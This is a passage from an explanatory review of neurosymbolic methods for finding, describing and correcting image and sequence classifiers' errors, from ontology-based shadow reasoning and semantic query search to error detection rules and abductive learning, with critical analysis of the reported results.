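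The ontology has no formula for where a shadow falls, so Alirezaie and colleagues had to design that step themselves. Within a suspect region, the program marks the pixels that are lowest compared with the neighbouring regions as shadow. It calculates a region's height by averaging the elevation values of its pixels, but the paper doesn't specify where those values come from when a dataset has no elevation data.

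They also tested the method on UC Merced, a public collection of small aerial images, after merging its labels into eight classes. Overall accuracy rose on all three datasets:

| Training data | Without the reasoner | With the reasoner | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 81.4% | 86.7% | 28% |
| Boden | 73.2% | 81.3% | 30% |
| UC Merced | 77.5% | 83.3% | 26% |

The first two rows each describe a classifier trained in one city and tested on both.

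Accuracy fell on some classes. The classifier trained on Stockholm dropped from 88.8% to 84.2% on vegetation and from 92.5% to 90.6% on buildings. It labelled more vegetation as "road" than before, which Alirezaie and colleagues attribute to height not separating vegetation well from roads, because the vegetation class includes both lawns and trees. The classifier trained on Boden lost 0.2 percentage points on vegetation. On UC Merced, accuracy on "non-vegetation ground", which combines soil, sand and scrub, fell from 81.8% to 75.2%.

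The Stockholm classifier improved most on roads, from 66.4% to 86.4%, but little of that gain came from correcting the kinds of shadow error in the published examples, which involve water and railroads. After retraining, the share of road pixels labelled "water" fell from 0.6% to 0.3%, and the share labelled "railroad" fell from about 0.7% to 0.1% (assuming that a minus sign in the published table is a misprint, since it would make the earlier share negative). Nearly all of the 20-point gain came from roads that the classifier had labelled as vegetation or buildings. Some of those roads may also have been in shadow.

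The other two classifiers made large gains that have no obvious connection to shadows. The one trained on Boden had labelled 16.7% of water pixels as buildings, and retraining cut that to 0.1%. On UC Merced, accuracy on cars rose from 62.7% to 94.6%, mainly because the classifier stopped labelling cars as airplanes. For that dataset, Alirezaie and colleagues had added a rule about the size of objects.

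Another experiment compared the program's height estimates with measured elevation data for Stockholm. A classifier trained on colours and estimated heights reached 80.6% accuracy, and one trained on colours and measured heights reached 82.8%. The estimates did better on vegetation and buildings, and the measurements did better on roads, water and railroads. This suggests the estimates are a reasonable substitute where nobody has measured the heights. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on colours alone, so it doesn't show how much either kind of height data helped.

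### What other researchers did with the idea

Yansheng Li, Song Ouyang and Yongjun Zhang of Wuhan University used the semantic referee as a baseline in *Collaboratively boosting data-driven deep learning and knowledge-guided ontological reasoning for semantic segmentation*. The referee raised the accuracy of their plain U-Net from 80.3% to 82.3% on UC Merced, and from 81.3% to 82.8% on aerial photographs of Potsdam, Germany. The gain on UC Merced was about a third of the gain Alirezaie and colleagues reported. Each group split the images at random and their plain networks had different accuracies, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they are consistent with a concern Cochez and Karim raised in review, that the method might help less when the original classifier is better.

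Li, Ouyang and Zhang thought the semantic referee had two weaknesses. It influenced the labels only indirectly, and it estimated shadows and heights from a map that still contained the classifier's mistakes. Their system first corrects suspect regions with fixed rules. For example, if a suspect "car" region has no pavement next to it, the system gives it the most common label among its reliable neighbours. After these corrections, it estimates shadows and heights for the next round of training.

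They reported the two steps separately. With the improved extra channels, the U-Net reached 83.7% on UC Merced, and applying the correction rules to its output raised this to 85.9%. On Potsdam, it reached 84.6% before the rules were applied and 85.5% after. The difference between the two figures for each dataset comes from the correction rules alone, which makes it easier to interpret than any result in the original experiments.

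In this version, the program uses one fixed rule to identify shadows. It marks a suspect region as shadow if the region is labelled pavement, ground, water or car and is next to a reliably labelled building. The rule assumes the hypothesis that came out of the Stockholm query, so the program no longer discovers shadows itself.

More recent systems use spatial knowledge during training. *Geographic knowledge graph-guided remote sensing image semantic segmentation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns knowledge about geographic objects from a knowledge graph into constraints on which pixels belong together and which objects occur together. *Neuro-Symbolic Spatial Reasoning in Segmentation* (2025) converts spatial relations into logical constraints and then into a penalty that the network learns to reduce. Both aim to prevent implausible labels, but neither diagnoses the mistakes that remain.

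### Did shadows cause the errors?

To support the causal claim, we would first need to know whether errors are unusually common beside buildings. The 136 Stockholm suspects that touched buildings don't tell us, because the paper gives no comparable count for regions that the classifier labelled with confidence. The useful number is a ratio:

P(touches a building | suspect) / P(touches a building | not suspect)

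In the 2018 experiment, 89 of the 100 suspects touched a building, so the numerator was 0.89. If 30% of the other regions touched a building, the ratio would be about 3, and buildings would be a useful clue. If 85% did, the ratio would be about 1.05, and the high count would mostly reflect the number of buildings in central Stockholm. An anonymous reviewer of Alirezaie and colleagues' first submission asked for this comparison, but the final paper doesn't include it.

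The comparison should also use regions of the same kind, such as those the official map shows as road, divided into the ones the classifier got right and the ones it got wrong. Alirezaie and colleagues had the official labels, so they could have counted actual errors instead of uncertain regions. Their counts leave out any shaded road that the classifier confidently labelled as water, but include a road that it labelled correctly with 65% certainty.

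A high ratio could have causes other than shadows. Regions beside buildings contain more pixels that mix roof and street, and a building's official outline may not quite match the photograph. To separate the effect of shadows from these other causes, someone could mark which roads lie in shadow and compare error rates for sunny and shaded roads that are equally close to buildings.

The improvement after retraining doesn't settle the matter either, because Alirezaie and colleagues added the shadow, height and inconsistency channels together, and the gain could come from any of them. An anonymous reviewer of their second version asked whether it came simply from elevation, which can be added without any reasoning. Testing every combination of the three channels, including none, would take eight training runs per dataset, which would have been feasible at the reported three hours or so per classifier.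 The elevation experiment covers only part of this, because it leaves out shadow and inconsistency.

The extra channels may also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the ontology's explanation of the errors. In Li, Ouyang and Zhang's system, a region reliably labelled "building" gets a high value in the height channel, and one labelled "road" gets a low value. The next round of training therefore receives a cleaned-up version of the previous round's labels. That alone could improve accuracy, since neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same class. A control experiment could test this by feeding back the region labels directly, without any rules about shadows or height, and measuring how much of the improvement remained.

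Later rounds also involve more training. Cochez and Karim suggested comparing the retrained network with an ordinary one trained for the same total time, but the final paper doesn't report that comparison or how much the results vary between repeated runs.

If the shadow channel were responsible for the whole gain, that would show that shadow information helps the classifier. But the original mistakes could still have come from a training set with too few shaded roads, and a larger set of photographs might have fixed them without an extra channel.

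A more direct way to test a cause is to change it and watch the classifier's output. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, do this for image classifiers in general. One model names the concepts visible in an image, another outlines each concept, and a third paints over it to match the background. If f(x) is the classifier's confidence in its original label for image x, and x′ is the image without the concept, the concept's score is

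s = f(x) − f(x′).

If removing a bird's beak from an image lowers the classifier's confidence in "macaw" from 0.90 to 0.50, the beak's score is 0.40. Russo and colleagues store the scores from many images in an ontology, which therefore records how the classifier behaves. OntoCity, by contrast, contains what people believe about cities.

With a ResNet-50 classifier, removing a concept reduced confidence by 47% on average, compared with 44% for concepts chosen by an earlier method, CE-FAM. These scores should be interpreted carefully, because removing "parrot" erases the whole bird while removing "beak" erases a small part of it. The method explains both correct and incorrect predictions, so it doesn't diagnose errors by itself.

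For the Stockholm roads, the equivalent experiment would be to brighten a shaded stretch to match the sunlit tarmac next to it, change nothing else, and rerun the original classifier. If the label changed from "water" to "road", the mistake in that image depended on the darkness. Darkening a sunlit road far from any building would test the same idea in reverse, and would show whether a nearby building affects the label when the colour is the same.

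## Can a knowledge graph describe the inputs a model gets wrong?

Brightening a shaded road tests a suspicion that someone already has, but when a classifier makes thousands of mistakes, people first need an idea of what to test, such as "it gets dogs wrong when they lie on furniture". A knowledge graph can supply the terms for such a description, and researchers have written programs that search for these descriptions. Most of the programs treat the classifier as a black box, meaning they use its inputs and outputs but not the network inside.

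### Searching for a query

In *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues start with a set of examples annotated with facts from a knowledge graph. The classifier receives the photograph or sound recording, while the search program receives only the facts and the classifier's label. The program looks for a query, a list of conditions like those used to search a database, that returns exactly the examples to which the classifier gave a particular label. A query can mention relations between objects, and it can use general terms because a reasoning program adds whatever the ontology implies. For example, a picture that contains a sofa also counts as containing furniture.

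Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers*, had already set out the search step by step:

1. For each example with the label, write the most specific query it satisfies, which includes every known fact about it.
2. Take the two most similar queries and replace them with the most specific query that covers both.
3. Delete redundant conditions and save the result as a candidate, or drop it if it is still too long.
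4. Repeat until fewer than two queries remain.

Let A be the examples a candidate query returns and P the examples that the classifier gave the label. The program scores the candidate by precision and recall, with A as the positive answers and P as the true cases, and by a third measure, degree, which is 1 only when A and P are the same:

degree = |A ∩ P| / |A ∪ P|

A query with precision 1 gives a rule that has no exceptions in the annotated set, such as "if the picture contains a giraffe, the classifier labels it 'zoo'". Liartis and colleagues call such a rule correct because it matches the classifier's behaviour, even if the classifier's labels are all wrong.

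To describe errors instead of labels, we can let P be the misclassified examples. Here is an invented case with six photographs of dogs:

| Image | Annotated facts | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog lies on sofa; lamp | cat |
| 2 | dog lies on armchair; lamp | cat |
| 3 | dog lies on bed; lamp | cat |
| 4 | dog stands beside sofa | dog |
| 5 | dog lies on grass | dog |
| 6 | dog stands on sand | dog |

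The program first merges images 1 and 2. They have no piece of furniture in common, but the ontology classes sofas and armchairs as furniture, so the merged query is "a dog lies on furniture, and there is a lamp". Image 3 satisfies this too, so the last merge changes nothing. The query returns images 1, 2 and 3, and all its scores are 1. We can see which conditions matter by trying shorter queries:

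| Query | Images returned | Precision | Recall | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog lies on furniture | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| there is a lamp | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| there is furniture | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| a dog lies on a sofa | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The top two queries fit the errors equally well, and nothing in the six images favours either. A new photograph of a dog on a sofa with no lamp would help separate them. Both could also be wrong. Perhaps the three rooms were dim and the classifier handles dim photographs badly, but no query can include dimness if nobody annotated it. Liartis and colleagues give a similar warning about a cough classifier. If every patient with a sore throat also had a short recording, the search could not show which of the two mattered.

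A description can also match the errors by coincidence. There are 20 ways to choose three images out of six, so an irrelevant fact that is true of three random images has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three errors exactly. If the annotations contained 100 such facts, we would expect about five to match by chance. Testing each description on new images would remove most of these coincidental matches.

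### A planted bias in pictures of blocks

Liartis and colleagues tested the search on CLEVR-Hans3, a deliberately biased set of pictures of simple shapes. A picture belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training pictures for this class, the large cube is always grey, but in the test pictures it can be any colour. Their network, a ResNet34, reached 99.4% accuracy on validation pictures with the same bias, yet recognised only 118 of the 750 test pictures in class 1.

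For the label "class 1", the search returned the query "a large gray cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object". It matched 83 of the 125 pictures with that label and no others (precision 1). Liartis and colleagues then removed one condition at a time. Without the metal object, the query matched 93 pictures, all in class 1. Without the word "gray", it matched 655 pictures, of which the network had put only 108 in class 1.

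Subtracting one query's results from the other's shows that all 83 pictures with a gray cube got the label, but only 25 of the other 572 did, or about 4%. This is strong evidence that the colour matters, although the cleanest test would be to redraw the same scenes with the cube in another colour. The satellite study lacks such a comparison because it counted uncertain regions beside buildings but not confident ones.

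The 547 pictures that did not get the label are errors by the definition of class 1. A natural description of them is "a large cube that isn't gray", but the search couldn't have produced it because its queries can't include "not". The search would need a separate query for each of the other seven colours, or someone would have to add "non-gray" to the vocabulary.

The published experiments search for descriptions of labels, and Liartis and colleagues leave a search over false positives and false negatives to future work. They examined one small group of errors by hand. Two images matched the query "a small yellow sphere and a large blue sphere", the true definition of class 3, but the network put them in class 1. Both contained a large gray cube. Two images are weak evidence on their own, but they fit the bias found in class 1.

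That bias was known beforehand. Liartis and colleagues also ran an experiment without a planted bias, using 273 photographs that a scene classifier had labelled "desert sand" or "desert road", the two classes it confused most. The query terms came from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges words from general to specific. The query "an animal" described "desert road" with precision 0.72 and recall 0.84. The best query for "desert sand" was a road together with an "instrumentality", a WordNet category that includes vehicles, with precision 0.92 and recall 0.56. So the classifier tended to label photographs of roads "desert sand" and photographs of animals, such as giraffes, "desert road". Heat maps of a few photographs suggested that it was responding to the animals, roads and vehicles.

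Liartis and colleagues suspect that some training photographs had the wrong labels. An error in the list that matches the network's output numbers to class names could produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the queries which happened. The pattern could also easily be a coincidence, since the graph had 1,155 concepts for describing 273 photographs.

A further experiment compared the search with two rule-learning programs that use no knowledge graph, RuleMatrix and Skope-rules. The data were a table of mushrooms with 22 features each, so there was no ontology to help. The scores show how often each set of rules agreed with a neural network on mushrooms held back for testing:

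| Method | Agreement, 100 examples | Agreement, 1,000 examples | Conditions per rule, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query search | 92.7% | 100% | 14.2 |
| RuleMatrix | 94.5% | 99.9% | 1.3 |
| Skope-rules | 97.0% | 98.5% | 2.3 |

The query search needed more examples and produced much longer rules, because it starts from everything known about an example and removes only what it must. A rule with 14 conditions may predict the network's output perfectly and still leave a reader unsure which conditions matter.

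### The smallest change that alters the label

A description of a group of inputs may not help someone who wants to understand one mistake. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the output. The smallest change in pixels may be invisible to a person, so Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Choose your Data Wisely*, measure the change in what the input means.

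Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, developed this idea further by representing each image as a graph of objects and relations, then looking for the most similar image that the classifier puts in another class. To explain a mistake, one can choose the image's true class as that other class. Replacing one object with another counts as a larger change if they are further apart in WordNet, so changing a sofa into an armchair is a smaller change than changing it into grass.

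In the dog example, image 4 is a plausible counterfactual for image 1. If we list only the objects, image 1 has a dog, a sofa and a lamp, and image 4 has a dog and a sofa. The only edit is to remove the lamp, so the lamp looks responsible. The graphs also include relations, so they show a second edit, from "lies on" to "stands beside", which is another possible cause.

Finding the lowest-weight set of edits that turns one graph into another is NP-hard, so Dimitriou and colleagues trained a graph neural network to estimate which graphs are close. On 500 densely annotated photographs, the network's top result matched that of the slower reference calculation only 24.8% of the time, and the reference answer was in its top four 49% of the time. Users will therefore often see a similar image that isn't the most similar one. On photographs of birds, the top result was right 19.4% of the time, compared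 with 2.2% for the method of Dervakos and colleagues, run there without relations, and 1.9% for a method that swaps regions of pixels.

After studying examples of these explanations, student volunteers predicted with 93.9% accuracy which of two bird classes the classifier would choose. Volunteers who saw only the graphs and edits, without photographs, reached 89.3%. The published figure for the pixel-based method was 82.1%. The volunteers only had to learn to tell two classes apart, which is easier than finding out why a classifier went wrong.

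Both labels are the classifier's actual outputs, but the images are different photographs and may differ in many ways that nobody annotated. Deleting "lamp" from the facts about image 1 doesn't produce a photograph of the same dog without the lamp, so we can't run the classifier on the edited version. The method can still suggest problems to investigate. Dimitriou and colleagues applied it to a prize-winning program that predicts COVID-19 from coughs and found the same gender bias that Dervakos and colleagues' method had revealed.

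### Concepts that would correct a mistake

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) do without the missing photograph by editing the numbers inside the network. Their method needs access to the network's internals, and it uses a plain list of concepts instead of a knowledge graph.

Adding "stripes" to the list takes 100 images with stripes and 100 without. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the numbers that the network computes for each image just before its final step. The direction that separates the two sets becomes the vector for "stripes". Each concept's classifier had to be at least 70% accurate on new images, and 168 of 170 concepts passed.

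Suppose the network labels a zebra as an African hunting dog. Let b(x) be its internal numbers for the image x, t the final step, y the correct label and C the list of concept vectors. The program looks for the amounts w of each concept that minimise

L(y, t(b(x) + wC)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂

The loss L is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The other two terms keep the changes small and favour using few concepts. Limits on w prevent the program from adding a concept that the image already has or removing one that it lacks. A large positive amount for "stripes" means more stripes would have pushed the network towards "zebra".

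To test the method against known answers, Abid and colleagues trained 20 models to recognise five animals. They planted a false association in each model by always showing one animal with the same concept, such as dogs with snow. They then gave the method 50 misclassified images of that animal without the concept. On average, the planted concept was among the method's top three concepts for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 73% for an earlier method, CoCoX. The figure was 4% when they ran their method on a model without the planted association, so the method wasn't just reacting to the content of the images.

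Recovering the planted association isn't quite the same as finding the cause of each mistake, as three of the 20 models show:

| Planted association | Accuracy with companion | Accuracy without it | Mistakes with the companion in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and snow | 76% | 12% | 100% |
| Dog and grass | 96% | 56% | 70% |
| Elephant and building | 82% | 72% | 100% |

The elephant model got 28% of images without buildings wrong and 18% of images with buildings wrong. With only 50 images in each set, the difference could be due to chance. If the two sets were otherwise equally difficult, most of the mistakes on images without buildings would have happened anyway, yet the method put "building" in the top three for every one of them. Adding more "building" to the network's numbers might correct a mistake that really came from an odd camera angle, so a successful correction doesn't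 show that the missing building caused the mistake.

The results also depend on the list of concepts. When Abid and colleagues removed "bed" from the list, the method returned "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard" for the dogs that the model associated with beds, which would lead most people to think of beds. When they removed "snow", the top results were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", and it would be hard to guess snow from those.

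They also tested the method on two medical classifiers. One had trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin and only 24 on dark skin. "Dark skin type" was among the three most harmful concepts for 23 of the 24 dark-skinned test cases that the classifier got wrong. The other classifier, which detects collapsed lungs, had trained only on X-rays from the front or back. For all 150 mistakes on side views, the method ranked "lateral view" as the most harmful concept. Both answers are plausible and useful, but the X-ray test didn't include side views that the classifier got right. If the method rated "lateral view" just as harmful on those, the concept wouldn't explain why the classifier got some side views wrong and others right.

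### Naming errors without a hand-built graph

Annotating images by hand is expensive, and newer models can do some of the work. Dimitriou and colleagues first used a program that generates graphs directly from photographs, then a captioning model followed by a program that turns captions into graphs. They tested both methods on web photographs that people had sorted into "driver" and "pedestrian". Both methods produced similar edits for turning a pedestrian into a driver, such as adding a helmet. Some of the edits were too generic to be useful, which they blame on annotation errors.

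Other methods do not use a graph. *Domino* (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) uses a model trained to match images with text to group similar errors and find a phrase close to each group. In tests on 1,235 problems with a known error group, it found 36% of the groups and produced the exact name in 35% of the problems. Conceptual counterfactuals scored 95%, but on an easier task. Domino had to find the group as well as name it, whereas Abid and colleagues gave their method the relevant mistakes, a list that contained the answer, and three guesses.

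*LADDER* (2025), by Ghosh and colleagues, adds a large language model. The program searches text such as captions or radiology reports for sentences that match a class's correctly classified images better than its misclassified ones. The language model uses these sentences to propose attributes that might explain the difference. The program then estimates which images have each attribute and checks whether the classifier is less accurate on those without it.

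A language model can propose "dim lighting" for the photographs of dogs on furniture even if nobody annotated the lighting. But the program also relies on a model to decide which photographs are dim, and if that model labels photographs of dark sofas as dim, the accuracy check will seem to confirm the wrong description. With a hand-built graph, someone can look up the facts recorded for each image and correct any that are wrong.

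## Can rules be learned that say when a model is wrong?

A description such as "a dog lies on furniture" can still be useful after an investigation ends. If a classifier often labels dogs on furniture as cats, a program can check each new picture for furniture and, if it finds any, treat the label "cat" as doubtful. The computer scientist Paulo Shakarian and several groups of co-authors have developed such rules, called error detection and correction rules. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) applied them to GPS recordings of journeys, and *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) restated the theory in terms of probability. The rules can be learned from only the model's outputs and a set of examples with known answers, so they suit models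 whose internals nobody can inspect.

### From a condition to a rule

Shakarian and colleagues use the example of a classifier that can attach several labels to a photograph of a car: Ford, Toyota, Dodge, US or Japan. Suppose it attaches both "Toyota" and "US" to one photograph. An error detection rule for Toyota could be

error_toyota(X) ← pred_toyota(X) ∧ cond_us(X)

The arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and". The label "Toyota" is suspect for photograph X if the classifier predicted Toyota and the condition "us" holds, which here means that it also predicted US. A rule can list several conditions, any one of which is enough. An error correction rule then proposes a new label:

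corr_dodge(X) ← cond_us(X) ∧ pred_toyota(X)

The detection rule resembles a constraint that forbids the pair, but it also specifies which label to reject. In Reiter's terms, "Toyota" and "US" form a conflict, and dropping either label removes it. The rule drops "Toyota" because that label was often wrong when the pair occurred in past examples. If "US" was often wrong too, a second rule could flag it in the same photograph.

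People choose the candidate conditions, and a program learns from data which ones belong in each rule. Some conditions come from domain knowledge, such as a speed above a limit taken from the training data. Others are the same model's labels at another level of a hierarchy, as in the car example. A condition can also be the output of a different model, such as a network trained only to identify buses.

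### What a rule gains and what it costs

Applying a detection rule means withdrawing the predictions it flags. For a given class, let P and R be the model's precision and recall, q the share of its predictions of that class for which the condition holds, and e the share of those flagged predictions that are wrong. Shakarian and colleagues prove that

gain in precision = q/(1 − q) × (e − (1 − P))

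loss of recall = q × (1 − e) × R/P

The first formula shows that precision rises only if the flagged predictions are wrong more often than the model's predictions of that class overall. The second shows that recall falls whenever the rule discards correct predictions. Neither formula requires errors to be independent, which is useful because the errors of components that share a network may not be.

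Suppose a model predicts a class 1,000 times and is right 800 times. A condition holds for 100 of those predictions, and 60 of the 100 are wrong. Withdrawing all 100 leaves 900 predictions, 760 of them right, so precision rises from 80% to 84.4%. The formula gives the same gain: (0.1/0.9) × (0.6 − 0.2) ≈ 0.044. If recall was 50%, the class has 1,600 true cases, and the model now finds 760 of them instead of 800, so recall drops to 47.5%. The F1 score falls from 0.615 to 0.608, so the rule is worth having only where a wrong label does more harm than a missing one.

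Xi and colleagues' learning program builds a rule one condition at a time. The user sets ε, the largest acceptable loss of recall. With ε = 0.05 and 1,600 true cases, the rule may discard up to 80 correct predictions. The program keeps adding whichever condition catches the most further errors within that limit, and stops when no other condition fits. This can add conditions that lower precision. Suppose a second condition flags 35 more predictions, 5 wrong and 30 right. The program adds it because it fits the limit, even though precision drops from 84.44% to 84.39%.

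The program in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for the rule that detects errors with the highest F1. The model made 200 errors on this class, and the first condition alone flags 60 of them, with a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.40. Adding the second condition lowers the F1 to about 0.39, so this program would leave it out.

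### Why correction is harder than detection

Of the 100 flagged predictions, 40 are right. Suppose that 35 of the rest belong to class β and the other 25 to various classes. Flagging the group makes sense, since most of its labels are wrong. Yet the original label is still the best single guess for the group, because relabelling everything as β would fix 35 errors and create 40.

Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling flagged cases as β cannot raise the model's precision for β unless the share of those cases that belong to β is higher than that precision. Suppose the model had predicted β 500 times and was right 400 times. Adding these 100 cases, of which 35 belong to β, would lower its precision from 80% to 435/600, or 72.5%. A useful correction needs a further condition that separates the 35 from the rest.

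With only two classes the problem is smaller, because a wrong answer has only one possible replacement.

### Journeys, vehicles and metal prices

Xi and colleagues tested the rules on GeoLife, a public collection of GPS recordings. The task was to classify journeys as walking, cycling, bus, driving or train. Earlier studies had let parts of one journey appear in both the training and test data, so Xi and colleagues used a split with no overlap. They learned rules for three networks: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects local patterns; LRCN, which adds a component that tracks order over time; and LRCNa, their version of LRCN with an attention mechanism. The conditions in the rules were a speed limit and the outputs of a yes-or-no classifier for each class.

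| Network | Precision of error detection | Recall of error detection | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 98.7% | 98.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| LRCN | 99.6% | 78.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| LRCNa | 99.9% | 94.1% | 75.1% | 76.3% |

The rules found most of the errors with hardly any false alarms, but correcting the flagged labels barely helped. If both sets of figures come from the same test journeys, replacing each of the CNN's flagged labels with a random choice among the other four classes would have raised accuracy by nearly six points. The correction program rejects such guesses because it allows a relabelling only if it is right more often than the model's existing predictions of the new class. This protects precision but misses gains in accuracy.

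In another test, Xi and colleagues removed walking and driving from the training data. The rules raised accuracy by 6.4% to 8.5%, even though they could not assign either missing class. Once the rule learner had 20% of the samples from those classes, accuracy reached 65% for all three networks.

Kricheli and colleagues worked with pictures that have two labels, a broad one such as "tank" and a specific one such as "T-72". They did not give the program the hierarchy. If it learned that "tank" is suspect whenever the specific label is "BM-30", a rocket launcher, it had in effect rediscovered part of the hierarchy. They compared their program with Xi and colleagues' and with a neural network trained to predict the classifier's errors. The scores are F1 for detecting errors:

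| Pictures | Neural detector | Xi and colleagues' program | Kricheli and colleagues' program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.2% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 69.0% | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| OpenImages, 36 classes | 63.7% | 46.5% | 65.8% |

The program recovered most of the true constraints, but fewer as Kricheli and colleagues corrupted more of the training labels. It can learn that a pair is forbidden only if the classifier sometimes produces that pair.

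Contradictions between the two labels were too rare to explain these scores alone. The vehicle classifier gave contradictory labels to 126 of 1,621 test pictures but got the specific label wrong on about 740, so contradictions could reveal at most about a sixth of those errors. Most of the detection must have come from the program's other conditions, which were the outputs of a second classifier and of yes-or-no classifiers for single classes.

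Kricheli and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with a penalty for breaking the recovered constraints. Accuracy on the specific vehicle labels rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, or about 130 more pictures labeled correctly. The number of pictures with contradictory predictions fell by 39, from 126 to 87, so fewer contradictions probably explain only part of that gain. On ImageNet and OpenImages, accuracy on the specific labels rose by 0.5 and 2.4 points, respectively.

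Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024), in *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach*, chose a problem with two classes: will a metal's price spike the next day? They counted a price as a spike if it was more than two standard deviations from its 20-day average. They trained networks on the first 60% of daily prices from 2020 to 2023 and tested them on the rest. One network made the prediction, and the other networks' predictions served as conditions. These are the results for the network with the best F1 on each metal:

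| Metal | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after | F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.65, 0.85 | 0.73, 0.83 |
| Copper | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.76, 0.77 |
| Magnesium | 0.52, 0.53 | 0.65, 0.79 | 0.58, 0.64 |
| Nickel | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.59 | 0.53, 0.60 |

The rules could only change "no spike" to "spike", so recall could not fall. Precision hardly fell, which is more impressive. But the published comparison covers only single networks, so it doesn't show whether a simple vote among the same networks would have done as well.

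Later work extends the rules by combining them across several models (*Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, 2025) and by learning them without domain knowledge (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, 2026).

### Correcting what a network perceives

Error detection rules apply to a model that has finished training. Abductive learning uses knowledge earlier, to correct a network's perceptions while it is still learning. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, demonstrated it on pictures of handwritten binary equations. The training labels show only whether each equation is correct. Nobody labels the individual symbols or supplies the rules of addition. The program does know that an equation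 has the form X + Y = Z, and how to calculate digit by digit once it has some addition rules. It then repeats a cycle:

1. The network reads each picture as a string of symbols. An untrained network might read a correct equation as 11111.
2. A logic program checks the string against its knowledge. This one has no plus or equals sign, so it can't be an equation.
3. A search program replaces some of the symbols with blanks, giving 1?1?1.
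4. The logic program fills the blanks by abduction, giving 1+1=1, together with an addition rule that would make the equation true.
5. The network trains on the revised symbols.

The third step is a small diagnosis problem: the search program has to guess which symbols the network misread. The result in the fourth step is also wrong for binary addition, where 1+1 is 10. The picture might have shown 1+0=1. The program can't detect such a mistake from one equation, so it takes 5 to 10 equations at once and looks for symbols and addition rules that fit as many of them as possible.

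Dai and colleagues trained the system on equations of 5 to 8 symbols and tested it on equations of up to 26. Its accuracy stayed above 80%. Two purely neural systems were trained on equations of every length, but their accuracy still fell towards chance on the longer ones. The network also got better at reading single symbols, although nobody had labelled them. *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025) applies the same cycle of prediction, revision and retraining to genetics.

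Searching for the symbols to revise becomes impractical as the number of outputs grows. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, so there are 2⁸¹ sets of cells that might be wrong. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that this search usually limited abductive learning to fewer than ten outputs. The paper's method, abductive reflection, replaces the search with an extra output layer. For each cell, the network outputs a digit and a flag that marks whether the digit is suspect. A solver then erases the suspect digits and refills those cells using the rules of Sudoku.

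The network learns which cells to flag without separate labels for the flags. Hu and colleagues score a grid by giving one point for each row, column or box without a repeated digit, plus ten points if the whole grid is consistent. The network's reward is the rise in this score when the program erases the flagged cells. Erasing the entire grid would remove every contradiction, so training also penalizes the network for flagging more than about a fifth of the cells.

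On Sudoku puzzles given as ordinary digits, the method solved 97.4% of the grids. The same network without flags or a solver solved 55.6%, and three competing methods solved between 73% and 77%. However, a standard solver with no network solved all of them in almost the same time, 0.227 seconds for 1,000 puzzles compared with the method's 0.217, so there is little reason to use a network for puzzles like these. The network saved much more time with a slower solver, cutting 106 seconds to 32.

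Handwritten puzzles are a better test because a solver can't read them. Hu and colleagues first tried a separate network that reads single digits with 99.6% accuracy and passes them to the solver. If its errors were independent, it would read all 81 cells correctly in about 72% of puzzles, and one misread digit can make a puzzle unsolvable. This combination solved 67.8%. Abductive reflection solved 77.8%, or 93.5% when the part that reads the images had some training beforehand. With that head start, Hu and colleagues compared ways of choosing the suspect cells:

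| How the program chooses suspects | Share of the network's errors flagged | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| The 20% of cells with the lowest confidence | 82.6% | 64.3% |
| NASR, a separately trained network | 95.9% | 82.7% |
| Abductive reflection | 99.0% | 93.5% |

The original search had not finished after an hour. Hu and colleagues don't report precision, so we can't tell how many correct cells the method flagged. In Sudoku, flagging a correct cell does little harm, since the solver can usually restore the digit. A false alarm would matter more to someone using the flags to learn what the network gets wrong.

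### Consistent and still wrong

A revision can satisfy all the knowledge and still be wrong. In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (2026) trained classifiers on 24 pictures of birds and cats, divided into six groups of four, and revealed only how many cats were in each group. The pictures can be labelled in 9,216 ways that match every count. All 96 training runs matched the counts, but 93 mislabelled at least one picture. Runs that started from the same network and differed only in the direction of their updates gave different labels to a median of 10 pictures.

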